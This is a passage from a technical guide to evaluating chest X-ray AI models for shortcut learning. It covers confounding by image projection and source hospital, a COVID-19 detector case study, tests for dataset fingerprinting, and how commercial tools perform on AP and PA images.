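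The image network scored almost the same on emphysema (0.88) and edema (0.89). Projection alone scored 0.745 on edema but was no help in predicting emphysema, so the emphysema result is much better evidence that the network can detect the disease.

Subtracting the baseline from a model's AUC doesn't measure its diagnostic skill, because AUCs don't add up that way. If a model ranks every AP image above every PA image and has an AUC for edema of 0.75 within each projection, it correctly ranks all of the 53.7% of pairs in which the image with edema is AP and the one without is PA. It also correctly ranks three-quarters of the 41.6% with matching projections, for an overall AUC of 0.85. A published 0.85 for edema could therefore come from fairly weak detection, or from a model that ignores projection entirely. Telling these apart requires separate results for AP and PA images. Pereira and colleagues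 found that their own network caught more cases of edema on AP images and more hernias on PA images.

The baseline also has to come from the same test images as the model's AUC. If a researcher draws a test set mostly from outpatients, or removes the AP images, the figures in the table no longer apply.

Projection isn't a useful test for disease, even when the baseline is high. Flagging every AP image would catch 88% of the edema cases, but only about one in 22 flagged images would have edema.

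### Adding other acquisition records

When a dataset includes more of the acquisition record, an evaluator can fit a simple model to all of it. Baltruschat and colleagues trained a small network on age, sex and projection, without the image, and got an average AUC of 0.61. The projection-only figures in the table average about 0.58, so projection probably accounts for most of the network's predictive power. Averaging also obscures the result for edema, which is the most concerning.

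Researchers working on other kinds of images now run similar checks. *Meta-CLIP* (2026) describes fitting logistic regressions to seven CT acquisition fields, such as tube current and manufacturer, to measure how well they predict 18 findings. It leaves out age and sex, which can be related to disease independently of the scanner. *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* (2026) reports how well the records alone sort X-rays into four classes, using a score from 0 to 1 that weights the classes equally. Sex alone scored 0.14, the name of the bone 0.44, and all the permitted fields together 0.50. The researchers excluded two fields that someone could fill in only after looking at the X-ray. A chest X-ray baseline should also exclude such fields, and should keep all of a patient's images on the same side of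 the train-test split.

An attribute that predicts the diagnosis is dangerous only if it can also be detected from the image. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) measure both properties in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, calling them utility and detectability. In a set of skin photographs, the year and the original image size ranked as the greatest risks. A network could recover the original size even after the researchers had resized every photograph to the same dimensions. Projection can be detected almost perfectly from chest X-rays, so the risk depends mostly on how strongly projection predicts the finding in question. Drenkow and colleagues add that someone with medical knowledge must still decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a flaw or a legitimate clue.

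### Do age and sex explain the link?

In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, Josef Yayan (2026) analysed 112,104 ChestX-ray14 images, 40% of them AP, and reported odds ratios. The odds of a finding are the number of images with it divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio is the odds on AP images divided by the odds on PA images. Yayan used logistic regression to estimate this ratio for patients of the same age and sex. The last column below is calculated from the raw counts in the earlier table, without adjusting for age or sex.

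| Finding | Adjusted odds ratio, AP against PA | 95% interval | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 3.27 | 3.07–3.48 | 3.27 |
| Infiltration | 1.90 | 1.84–1.96 | 1.91 |
| Effusion | 1.66 | 1.60–1.72 | 1.63 |
| Atelectasis | 1.63 | 1.57–1.70 | 1.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | 1.19 | 1.10–1.28 | 1.17 |

The adjustment changes almost nothing, as expected given that the two groups were similar in age and sex. The mean age was 46.2 years for AP images and 47.3 for PA images, and men accounted for 59% and 55% of the images, respectively. The regression could not account for how ill the patients were because the dataset has no measure of severity, as Yayan acknowledges. The subgroup results have the same limitation. The odds ratio for infiltration stayed between 1.74 and 2.04 in every age group, but severely ill patients get AP images at any age.

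Yayan tested only five findings. They did not include edema, which has by far the strongest link to AP projection (unadjusted odds ratio about 11.5), or hernia and fibrosis, which are less common in AP images. The paper's suggestion that AP images show more of every finding therefore partly reflects which findings Yayan chose to test.

The intervals are too narrow because Yayan counted each image as independent. ChestX-ray14 has 3.6 images per patient on average, and one long stay in intensive care could supply many AP images of the same consolidation. Yayan's stated reason was that patient identifiers were "not consistently available", but Baltruschat and colleagues and Pereira and colleagues both split this dataset by patient, and *Deep Feature Learning* traces a recorded age of 155 to patient 27989. In *Exploratory associations between radiographic findings and metadata-derived proxies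 of 90-day follow-up* (2025), Yayan, Rasche and colleagues even corrected for repeated images of the same patients in this dataset, and checked their results using only each patient's first image.

The correction would matter most for cardiomegaly. On the logarithmic scale that regression uses, the interval for cardiomegaly would include 1 (no link) if it were about 2.3 times as wide. The interval for consolidation would have to be about 19 times as wide to include 1.

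Some of the paper's totals are also wrong. It reports 120,120 images and 32,717 patients, while the other studies report 112,120 and 30,805. The image total is probably a typing error, since 112,104 is only 16 short of 112,120. The missing 16 may be images with impossible ages, because the oldest patient in the analysis is 95. The paper also counts 63,360 images of men, 20 more than Yayan and colleagues found in the whole dataset. It describes AP images as more common in older groups, although the AP patients were a year younger on average. Despite these errors, the raw counts reproduce the odds ratios, so the main result stands.

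### Illness, appearance or wording

Severity of illness is the obvious explanation, since patients too weak to stand are more likely to have fluid in their lungs. Fibrosis and hernias are often long-standing conditions in people who can walk into the X-ray room. If severity explains the link, projection is a confounder and the labels may be accurate.

AP images could also make healthy organs look diseased. A radiologist might report the whitening from a shallow breath as infiltration or atelectasis, or mistake a magnified heart for an enlarged one. However, *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* notes that the shorter beam distance widens the chest's shadow as well as the heart's. If appearance were the main cause, cardiomegaly should have one of the largest odds ratios, but it has the smallest of the five. Radiologists know about the magnification and presumably allow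 for it. Effusions and pneumothorax are harder to see when the patient lies flat, so radiologists should report them less often on these images. The true excess of effusions among AP patients may therefore be larger than the labels suggest.

Report wording, which determines the labels, is the hardest to rule out. A radiologist reading a bedside image may write "infiltrate" for a haze that would get a more specific name on a clear PA image, and may not mention an old hernia. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* warns that ambiguous terms and hurried grammar make such labels less reliable, but it doesn't compare reports on AP and PA images.

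The counts limit these explanations. If AP and PA patients had edema equally often, and the PA labels were right, about nine in ten of the edema labels on AP images would have to be false. That is hard to believe, so illness must explain much of the link for edema. Under the same assumptions, only about four in ten of the infiltration labels on AP images would have to be false. Doctors use the word "infiltration" loosely, so appearance and wording could plausibly account for a good part of that difference between AP and PA images.

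The projection-only AUC is a fair baseline whichever explanation is right, but the consequences differ. If illness is the cause, a model that relies on projection will still do better than chance in hospitals that use AP images in the same way, but projection will not help it in an intensive care unit where every image is AP. If appearance or wording is the cause, some of the labels are wrong. A model that learns the same errors will then score higher for repeating them, and no AUC calculated from those labels can reveal the problem.

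### What paired images would settle

The best test would be to take an AP and a PA image of the same patient a few minutes apart. The disease would be the same in both, so any consistent difference in the readings would come from how the images were taken. Radiologists would read the images in random order, without knowing which ones are from the same patient, and record findings on a fixed form. Comparing the form with the usual written report would test the wording explanation.

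Only pairs with different readings help estimate the effect of projection. Suppose radiologists find consolidation on only the AP image in 30 pairs and on only the PA image in 10. The odds ratio within patients would be 30/10, or 3, close to the 3.27 in the full dataset, and appearance would explain most of the link between projection and diagnosis. If the split were 20 and 20, the ratio would be 1, and illness or wording would have to explain the link.

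Some patients in ChestX-ray14 have both PA and AP images, although Yayan writes that paired images were not available. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) shows an example of such a pair. These pairs are weaker evidence than images taken minutes apart, because patients often switch from PA to AP when they become too ill to stand. A study planned to take both views minutes apart would have to leave out the sickest patients, because they can't stand for a PA image.

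PadChest allows a rougher check that needs no new X-rays. Bustos and colleagues separated AP images of upright patients from AP images of patients lying down, which ChestX-ray14 does not do. If a finding is much more common in the patients lying down, beam direction can't be the reason, because it is the same in both groups. This comparison would still not separate the effects of posture from those of illness.

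## Testing whether a model recognises where an image came from

Besides projection, hospitals differ in their machines, processing software, corner markers and patients, and many datasets have no metadata fields for these features. An evaluator can test for all these differences at once by training a classifier to predict which hospital, department or dataset each image came from. If the classifier succeeds on images from new patients, the images contain information that identifies their source.

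A model's success at recognising where an image came from is only weak evidence that a diagnostic model relies on the source. Knowing the source helps with diagnosis only if the disease is more common in one source than in another, and a diagnostic model may ignore the source even then. The evaluator therefore also uses the same formula as for projection to calculate how well the source alone predicts the diagnosis, and checks whether the diagnostic model's scores depend on the source.

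### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) raised this concern in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, which *PLOS Medicine* published as *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 frontal images: all 112,120 from the NIH's ChestX-ray14, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from the Indiana collection.

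The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, since about 80% of its images with a recorded machine type were taken on portable machines, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, because the program used to label its reports marked pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

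A network trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%). The metal markers that radiographers use to show left and right were strong clues, but the network could also identify the source from other parts of the image. Zech and colleagues divided its output for each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of these identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Each region's output also depends on surrounding pixels, so the clues may be less widespread than this count suggests. Even so, covering the markers would probably not hide the source.

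A program that scores every Mount Sinai image 1 and every NIH image 0 can predict pneumonia using only the image's source. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia (91.5%) and 27,881 of the 138,648 without it (20.1%), so the program's AUC is 0.5 + (0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for a similar rule on the test images alone. Their accuracy figures imply that about 36% of the Mount Sinai test images showed pneumonia, a slightly higher rate than in the full dataset.

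They then trained pneumonia detectors on images from one or both hospitals. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, covers pairs in which the image with pneumonia comes from one hospital and the image without it comes from the other.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC at Indiana | Cross-hospital pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
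| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 79% |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 | 89% |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 | 98% |

The model trained on both hospitals has an impressive pooled AUC of 0.931, yet within each hospital it was no better than a model trained there alone. Its advantage came from the cross-hospital pairs, which make up about 75.5% of all pairs in the pooled test. Another 18.3% are pairs within Mount Sinai and 6.3% are pairs within the NIH. If c is the share of cross-hospital pairs ranked correctly, then

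0.931 = 0.183 × 0.805 + 0.063 × 0.733 + 0.755 × c,

which makes c about 0.98. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would also get 98% of these pairs right.

The model ranked 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, up from 79% for the model trained only on NIH images, but did no better within either hospital. This is strong evidence that it used the hospital an image came from. Sicker patients at Mount Sinai can explain some of the correct rankings, because even the NIH-only model got most of the pairs right, but they can't easily explain an improvement that appears only across hospitals.

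The AUC of the model trained on both hospitals fell from 0.931 on the internal test (new images from the training hospitals) to 0.815 on the external test (images from Indiana). Most of the fall probably happened because telling Mount Sinai and the NIH apart helped the model on the internal test but not in Indiana. Its AUC within each training hospital was below 0.815, which suggests that the fall was not mainly a loss of skill. The model also did better in Indiana than the other two models, although only 39 of the Indiana images had pneumonia and the 95% interval for its AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

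Sorting images by hospital cannot explain the other significant falls, because each of these test sets came from a single hospital. The NIH model dropped from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model dropped from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. Different labelling, different patients and shortcuts learned within the training hospital could all have contributed.

### Changing the pneumonia rate at each hospital

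Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that controlled the link between hospital and diagnosis. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. The hospital-only AUCs below are calculated from the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
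|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. As the rates moved apart, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. The rise in internal AUC is convincing because the interval for the balanced cohort (0.707 to 0.772) is well below that for the most unbalanced one (0.885 to 0.914).

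The evidence that the imbalance made the model worse elsewhere is weaker. The Indiana intervals for the most unbalanced cohort (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. Zech and colleagues compared each model's Indiana result with its own internal result, not with the other models' Indiana results. The unbalanced cohorts also took nearly all their pneumonia images from one hospital. A model trained on less varied examples of pneumonia could do worse elsewhere without using any shortcut.

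### Departments and scanner makes

Training on images from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem, because its departments may use different machines. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify whether Mount Sinai's portable images came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set.

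This was so easy because the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted grey levels, and those images carried distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), but knowing which of the two an image came from was almost useless for predicting it. The wards supplied about 94% of the portable images with pneumonia and 92% of those without it, so predicting pneumonia from the department alone gives an AUC of 0.51. A network can therefore recognise the source of every image and barely improve its pneumonia predictions. The improvement could be much larger if one make of scanner served intensive care and another served outpatients.

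### COVID-19 detectors

Early COVID-19 detectors were an extreme case, because many developers took positive images from one source and negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on images collected in the same way to find out what the networks had learned.

Dataset I combined ChestX-ray14, which predates COVID-19, with 408 images from GitHub-COVID, a collection taken from published papers and websites. Of the 408 images, 312 showed patients with COVID-19. Dataset II, which was meant to be a fairer test, combined 96,270 PadChest images with 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from BIMCV-COVID-19+. Both sources came from the Valencia region of Spain.

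DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset, but only 0.76 on Dataset II. The networks trained on Dataset II scored 0.995 internally and 0.70 on Dataset I, so using sources from the same region had not prevented the drop in performance.

An AUC of 0.99 on internal test data is no evidence that a network trained on Dataset I or II can detect COVID-19, because a program that knew only each image's source would score higher. In Dataset II, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other, so this program would have an AUC of exactly 1. In Dataset I, 96 of the 112,216 negative images came from GitHub-COVID, the same source as the positive images, which lowers the program's AUC to 0.9996.

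DeGrave and colleagues considered whether the complexity of the networks or the labels could explain the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem. Labels were a possible cause because images in published papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas many patients with a positive laboratory test have clear lungs. When the researchers trained on Dataset II and counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had seen possible signs of COVID-19, the AUC still fell from 0.973 internally to 0.74 externally.

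A study that avoided mixed sources suggests how hard the task is. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier trained and tested on patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first test set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year past the first. The patients differed from those in DeGrave and colleagues' study, so the comparison is rough, but both figures are much closer to the external results than to 0.99.

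### Which parts of the image changed the score

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted left–right markers. In some images they highlighted arrows added for publication, the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

The researchers then trained another set of networks to make negative images look positive and vice versa. These networks made the lungs hazier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 detectors usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. This confirms that the alterations included features the detectors relied on, but it doesn't show how much each feature mattered.

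Editing one feature at a time gives clearer evidence. In one example, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image, and fell only to about 99% for the positive one. In another example, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120.

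As a control, the researchers made the same kinds of edits with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The markers and shoulders changed the scores significantly more than the random patches did. These examples show that irrelevant features could shift a score substantially, but not how often those features changed a diagnosis.

### Why an external test can share the shortcut

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray projection, and these networks reached AUCs of about 0.95 or higher even on the dataset they were not trained on. A COVID-19 detector could therefore detect either cue in both datasets, but using it would help in both only if the cue were linked to COVID-19 in the same direction in each.

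Sex meets that condition, because men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 source than of the other source in both datasets, but sex alone gives an AUC of only about 0.54 in each. Projection does not meet it. AP images were less common in the COVID-19 source in Dataset I (26% of GitHub-COVID and 40% of ChestX-ray14) but more common in Dataset II (58% of BIMCV-COVID-19+ and 5% of PadChest). A detector that learned from Dataset I to associate PA images with COVID-19 would therefore lose accuracy on Dataset II. Shoulder position is a better candidate for a shared shortcut, because DeGrave and colleagues found similar differences in positioning in both datasets.

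Projection could still mislead an evaluator with other combinations of hospitals. In Dataset II, projection alone gives an AUC of 0.77. A detector trained at a hospital that also took AP images of its COVID-19 patients could reach the same AUC on Dataset II without recognising the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, since about half of the AUC above 0.5 disappeared on the external test and shared shortcuts may explain some of the rest. But the researchers did not measure how much those shortcuts contributed, so we don't know how much of the performance came from genuine signs.

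### How common such datasets were

*Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the datasets used in 201 peer-reviewed papers on COVID-19 X-rays. GitHub-COVID, the source of the positive images in Dataset I, appeared in 68% of the papers. About 60% used datasets from before the pandemic, mostly for images without COVID-19, and about a third used collections that others had assembled from existing datasets.

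These groups overlap, and Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues don't count how many papers took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. The 60% figure suggests that the practice was common but doesn't measure its exact frequency. They also cite an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni in which networks identified the source dataset with over 90% accuracy from the image borders alone, where no lung was visible.

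Some external tests used images that were also in the training data. One group trained on GitHub-COVID and validated on a collection from Hannover, whose images GitHub-COVID already included.

Researchers rarely used the better datasets. Only nine of the more than one hundred in the review had enough documentation to assess bias properly, and eight of those nine appeared in no more than two papers each. The review lists 6,540 images of people without COVID-19 in the BIMCV collection, so developers could eventually take images of people with and without the disease from the same hospitals. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each institution supply both, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

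### Naming the dataset after removing cues

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested whether a model could still recognise which dataset an image came from after the files were standardised. They used 100,000 frontal images from each of ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They saved all the images as JPEGs with the same compression setting, resized them to 512 × 512 pixels and avoided splitting any patient's images between the training and test sets. Before training, they shrank the images to 224 × 224 pixels and gave each one the same average brightness and contrast.

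They then trained networks to identify which dataset an image came from as more and more of the image was removed. The table gives the results for ResNet50, a common image network and the best of the three they tried. For each dataset, the F1 score combines the share of images assigned to it that belong there with the share of its images the network finds. Random guessing would score about 25 out of 100.

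| What remained of the image | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Area around the lungs, with the top corners blacked out | 99.3 |
| Lungs, heart and nearby vessels only | 99.0 |
| Outlines of the organs and bones | 88.6 |
| Filled shapes of the organs and bones | 86.6 |
| Area around the lungs, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8 |
| Area around the lungs, with every pixel shuffled | 62.5 |
| Area around the lungs, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.7 |

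Cropping out markers and borders made almost no difference. Shuffling patches destroys the overall anatomy but keeps the fine texture, and the network still did nearly as well. Shuffling every pixel leaves only the mix of grey levels, yet the network still scored well above chance. Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture matter more than anatomy.

The publishers' processing, such as the equalisation of the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR JPEGs, probably helps the model recognise where an image came from. Saving every image as a JPEG afterwards can't undo that processing. Training on images with randomly changed brightness and texture, and on blends of two images, lowered the model's score only to 96.0.

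Shape also helped identify which dataset an image came from, perhaps because the datasets contain different patients and projections. The lungs filled about 33% of the average PadChest image, compared with 26–27% in the other three datasets. PadChest has relatively few AP images, which are often taken of patients who cannot stand, and patients who can stand usually take deeper breaths. Squeezing images of different proportions into a square could also have changed the shapes of the organs.

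Dack and Dai also used heatmaps to show which parts of the cropped images influenced the networks' answers. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the lungs, even though the networks were identifying the source dataset rather than a disease. A heatmap centred on the lungs is therefore weak evidence that a diagnostic model has found disease there.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Dack and Dai didn't train a diagnostic model, so their results can't show whether one would use these cues, meaning that its diagnosis would depend on them. A network can encode an attribute without using it. In that case, someone could recover the attribute from the network's internal representation of the image, but the diagnosis wouldn't depend on it.

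*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines six foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. The researchers ran 230,697 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR through each model and kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model produces to represent each image. They then trained simple classifiers on the embeddings to recognise 24 patient attributes and to predict ten labels, most of them signs of disease.

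To measure how much the diagnostic classifier used each attribute, the researchers removed that attribute from the embeddings. They used linear regression to predict the embedding X from the attribute a, then subtracted the prediction X̂(a) to get the new embedding, X − X̂(a). For a yes-or-no attribute, this largely removes the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. They then retrained the classifier on the new embeddings and recorded how far its AUC fell.

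| Attribute | AUC for recognising it | Average fall in diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to recognise, but removing it barely changed the AUC. Removing heart failure, which was harder to recognise, lowered the AUC most. The strength of the link between attribute and finding, measured by the odds ratio, explained about half of the variation in how far the AUC fell. This fits Drenkow and colleagues' advice to consider how useful an attribute is as well as how easily a network can detect it.

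A large fall doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid in the lungs, so removing information about heart failure from the embedding also removes real signs of disease.

A small fall in diagnostic performance does not rule out that the classifier relied on the removed attribute. The method removes only what a linear regression can find, and a more flexible network could still recognise sex from the new embeddings with an AUC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues also retrained the diagnostic classifier after each removal, so the new classifier may have used other information in place of an attribute the original relied on. Because they left the foundation models unchanged, the results may not apply to models that developers train further for diagnosis.

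The study tested patient attributes at one hospital, so it can't show whether models use information about which hospital or scanner an image came from. In Zech and colleagues' pooled data, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at the NIH. Sex had a far weaker link with the findings in MIMIC-CXR, so the reassuring result for sex shouldn't be extended to hospitals in pooled data.

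### Evidence that a diagnosis depends on the source

The easiest check is to calculate the AUC within each hospital and compare it with the pooled AUC, as in the pneumonia example. It needs only the scores, labels and hospital names. If the pooled AUC is much higher, the model is benefiting from differences between hospitals, although some of these may be real differences in how ill the patients are.

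An evaluator can also draw a test set in which each hospital supplies the same number of images with the disease and the same number without it. Ranking the images by hospital alone then gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose a model has Zech and colleagues' AUCs of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, but ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Of all pairs of one image with the disease and one without, a quarter fall within each hospital. The model ranks half of the remaining, cross-hospital pairs correctly, so its AUC would be 0.25 × 0.805 + 0.25 × 0.733 + 0.25 = 0.63. If the hospital had no effect on its scores, the AUC should be close to 0.77. Differences in severity or labelling could also lower the AUC, so a low result is a reason to examine the images more closely.

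A lower AUC at one hospital than at another is poor evidence that a model uses an image's source in its diagnosis. Kim and colleagues found that diagnostic AUC differed between racial groups by an average of 0.071 across six models, and removing race from the embeddings reduced this gap only to 0.070. A model can likewise do worse at one hospital because the cases there are harder or the labels are less accurate.

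Retraining with different disease rates, as Zech and colleagues did, is a stronger test of whether the training data encourages a shortcut. But it requires access to the training process, and it tests the retrained models rather than the one on sale.

The most direct way to test a finished model is to change the suspected cue while leaving the patient's anatomy alone. The evaluator can swap markers, replace borders or apply another hospital's image processing to the same X-ray, and make control edits of similar size elsewhere. Repeating these edits on a random sample of images and counting how many scores cross the threshold would show how often the cue changes the result a doctor receives.

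## Comparing accuracy on AP and PA images

An evaluator who has checked the projection labels can score a finished system separately on AP and PA images. The comparison requires only the system's outputs, the reference labels and the projection of each image. The results matter to hospitals because intensive care units take mostly AP images and outpatient clinics take mostly PA images.

### Two commercial tools in Ankara

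Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, tested two commercial tools, called vendor A and vendor B in the study, on 1,707 images (1,378 PA and 329 portable AP) from a university hospital in Ankara, Turkey. Every patient also had a CT scan, within two days of the X-ray for findings that change quickly and within 14 days for the rest. Radiologists looked for each finding on the CT scan, then checked whether they could see it on the X-ray. A finding counted as present only if it was visible on both, and the researchers left out findings visible only on CT. Both tools ran at their manufacturers' default thresholds.

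For airspace disease (here edema, atelectasis, opacity or consolidation), vendor A's specificity was 94.8% on PA images and 82.1% on AP images. Vendor B's was 94.4% on PA and 86.1% on AP. Vendor A's false-positive rate was therefore more than three times as high on AP images as on PA images, and vendor B's was about two and a half times as high.

The two tools differed most on pleural effusion. Vendor B's sensitivity fell from 72.3% on PA images to 44.7% on AP images, while vendor A's fell only slightly, from 85.6% to 82.6%. The case counts, specificities and 95% intervals below are calculated from the study's published percentages and totals.

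| Tool and projection | Effusions flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A, PA | 250 of 292 | 86% (81–89%) | 87% (85–89%) |
| Vendor A, AP | 157 of 190 | 83% (77–87%) | 73% (66–79%) |
| Vendor B, PA | 211 of 292 | 72% (67–77%) | 94% (92–95%) |
| Vendor B, AP | 85 of 190 | 45% (38–52%) | 91% (86–94%) |

Vendor A kept its sensitivity on AP images, but its false alarm rate doubled from 13% to 27%. Vendor B raised few false alarms on AP images but missed more than half of the effusions. A different threshold can't explain either result, because moving the threshold should reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Each tool made many more errors of one kind without making fewer of the other. Both were therefore worse at distinguishing effusion from no effusion on AP images.

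Flags were more likely to be correct on AP images, however. About 77% of vendor A's effusion flags were correct on AP images, compared with 63% on PA images, because effusion was present in about half of the AP cases but only a fifth of the PA cases. An evaluator who compared only this figure would conclude that vendor A works better on AP images.

The study probably understates how much harder AP images are for the tools to read. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues excluded X-rays with severe motion blur or missing anatomy, problems that are more common in bedside images. They also left out 192 effusions that were visible only on CT, and 46.3% of these were in patients with portable images. If both tools missed all 192, vendor A's sensitivity for effusions seen on CT would be 63% on PA images and 56% on AP images, and vendor B's would be 53% and 30%. The results come from one hospital and include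 only patients whose doctors ordered a CT scan, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

### How the mix of projections changes overall figures

A tool's overall specificity is a weighted average of its specificities on PA and AP images. If s is the share of images without the finding that are PA, then

overall specificity = s × (specificity on PA) + (1 − s) × (specificity on AP).

Suppose 80% of one hospital's images without airspace disease are PA. Vendor A's specificity there would be 0.8 × 94.8% + 0.2 × 82.1% = 92.3%. At a second hospital, where only 20% are PA, the same tool's specificity would be 0.2 × 94.8% + 0.8 × 82.1% = 84.6%. The second hospital would get about 154 false alarms per 1,000 images without the disease, twice as many as the first.

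Overall sensitivity weights AP and PA images differently than overall specificity does, because it depends only on images that show the finding. In Ankara, about 87% of the cases without effusion were PA, compared with only 61% of those with effusion. Poor performance on AP images therefore affected overall sensitivity more than overall specificity.

Tools with the same overall accuracy can also differ in accuracy at a particular hospital, depending on its share of AP images. Vendor A was right in 1,534 of the 1,804 effusion cases and vendor B in 1,533, so both had an overall accuracy of 85%. But vendor B was more accurate on PA images (89.6% against 86.8%) and vendor A was more accurate on AP images (78.0% against 66.8%). If half the cases had been AP, with effusion as common within each projection as before, overall accuracy would have been 82% for vendor A and 78% for vendor B.

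Differences between hospitals are hard to interpret without separate results for AP and PA images. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested one tool at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its specificity for consolidation or opacity ranged from 73% to 92%. They list the mix of AP and PA images among the possible reasons but pool the two projections in their results. If the tool's specificity was 13 points lower on AP images than on PA images, as vendor A's was, the mix could explain at most 13 of the 19 points between the highest and lowest hospitals.

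### Case counts and intervals

For each projection, an evaluation should report the number of images with and without the finding, the AUC, and the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use. It should also give confidence intervals for each result and for the difference in results between the projections.

In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested four tools on images from 2,040 adults at four Danish hospitals. Two thoracic radiologists labelled the images using each patient's earlier and later scans, and a third settled disagreements. RSNA's press release about the study, *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), gives the number of images of each projection without each finding in its figure captions. Subtracting these numbers from the totals gives the number of images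 with each finding, and these counts show which comparisons the test can support.

| Finding | AP images with it | PA images with it |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 158 of 476 (33%) | 235 of 1,564 (15%) |
| Pleural effusion | 136 of 476 (29%) | 229 of 1,564 (15%) |
| Pneumothorax | 10 of 476 (2%) | 68 of 1,564 (4%) |

Specificity for airspace disease and pneumothorax was lower on AP images, as in Ankara. For effusion, specificity was lower on AP images for two tools and did not differ significantly for a third. The fourth tool doesn't assess AP images for effusion, so its published effusion results cover only PA images and aren't comparable with the other tools' results.

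The study had 466 AP images without pneumothorax, enough to measure specificity on AP images fairly well. Only ten AP images showed a pneumothorax, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. A tool that found eight of the ten would have a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 94%. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within five points takes roughly 250 images with the finding in each projection. Few test sets have that many AP images of an uncommon finding.

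For a difference between two independent groups, an approximate 95% interval is

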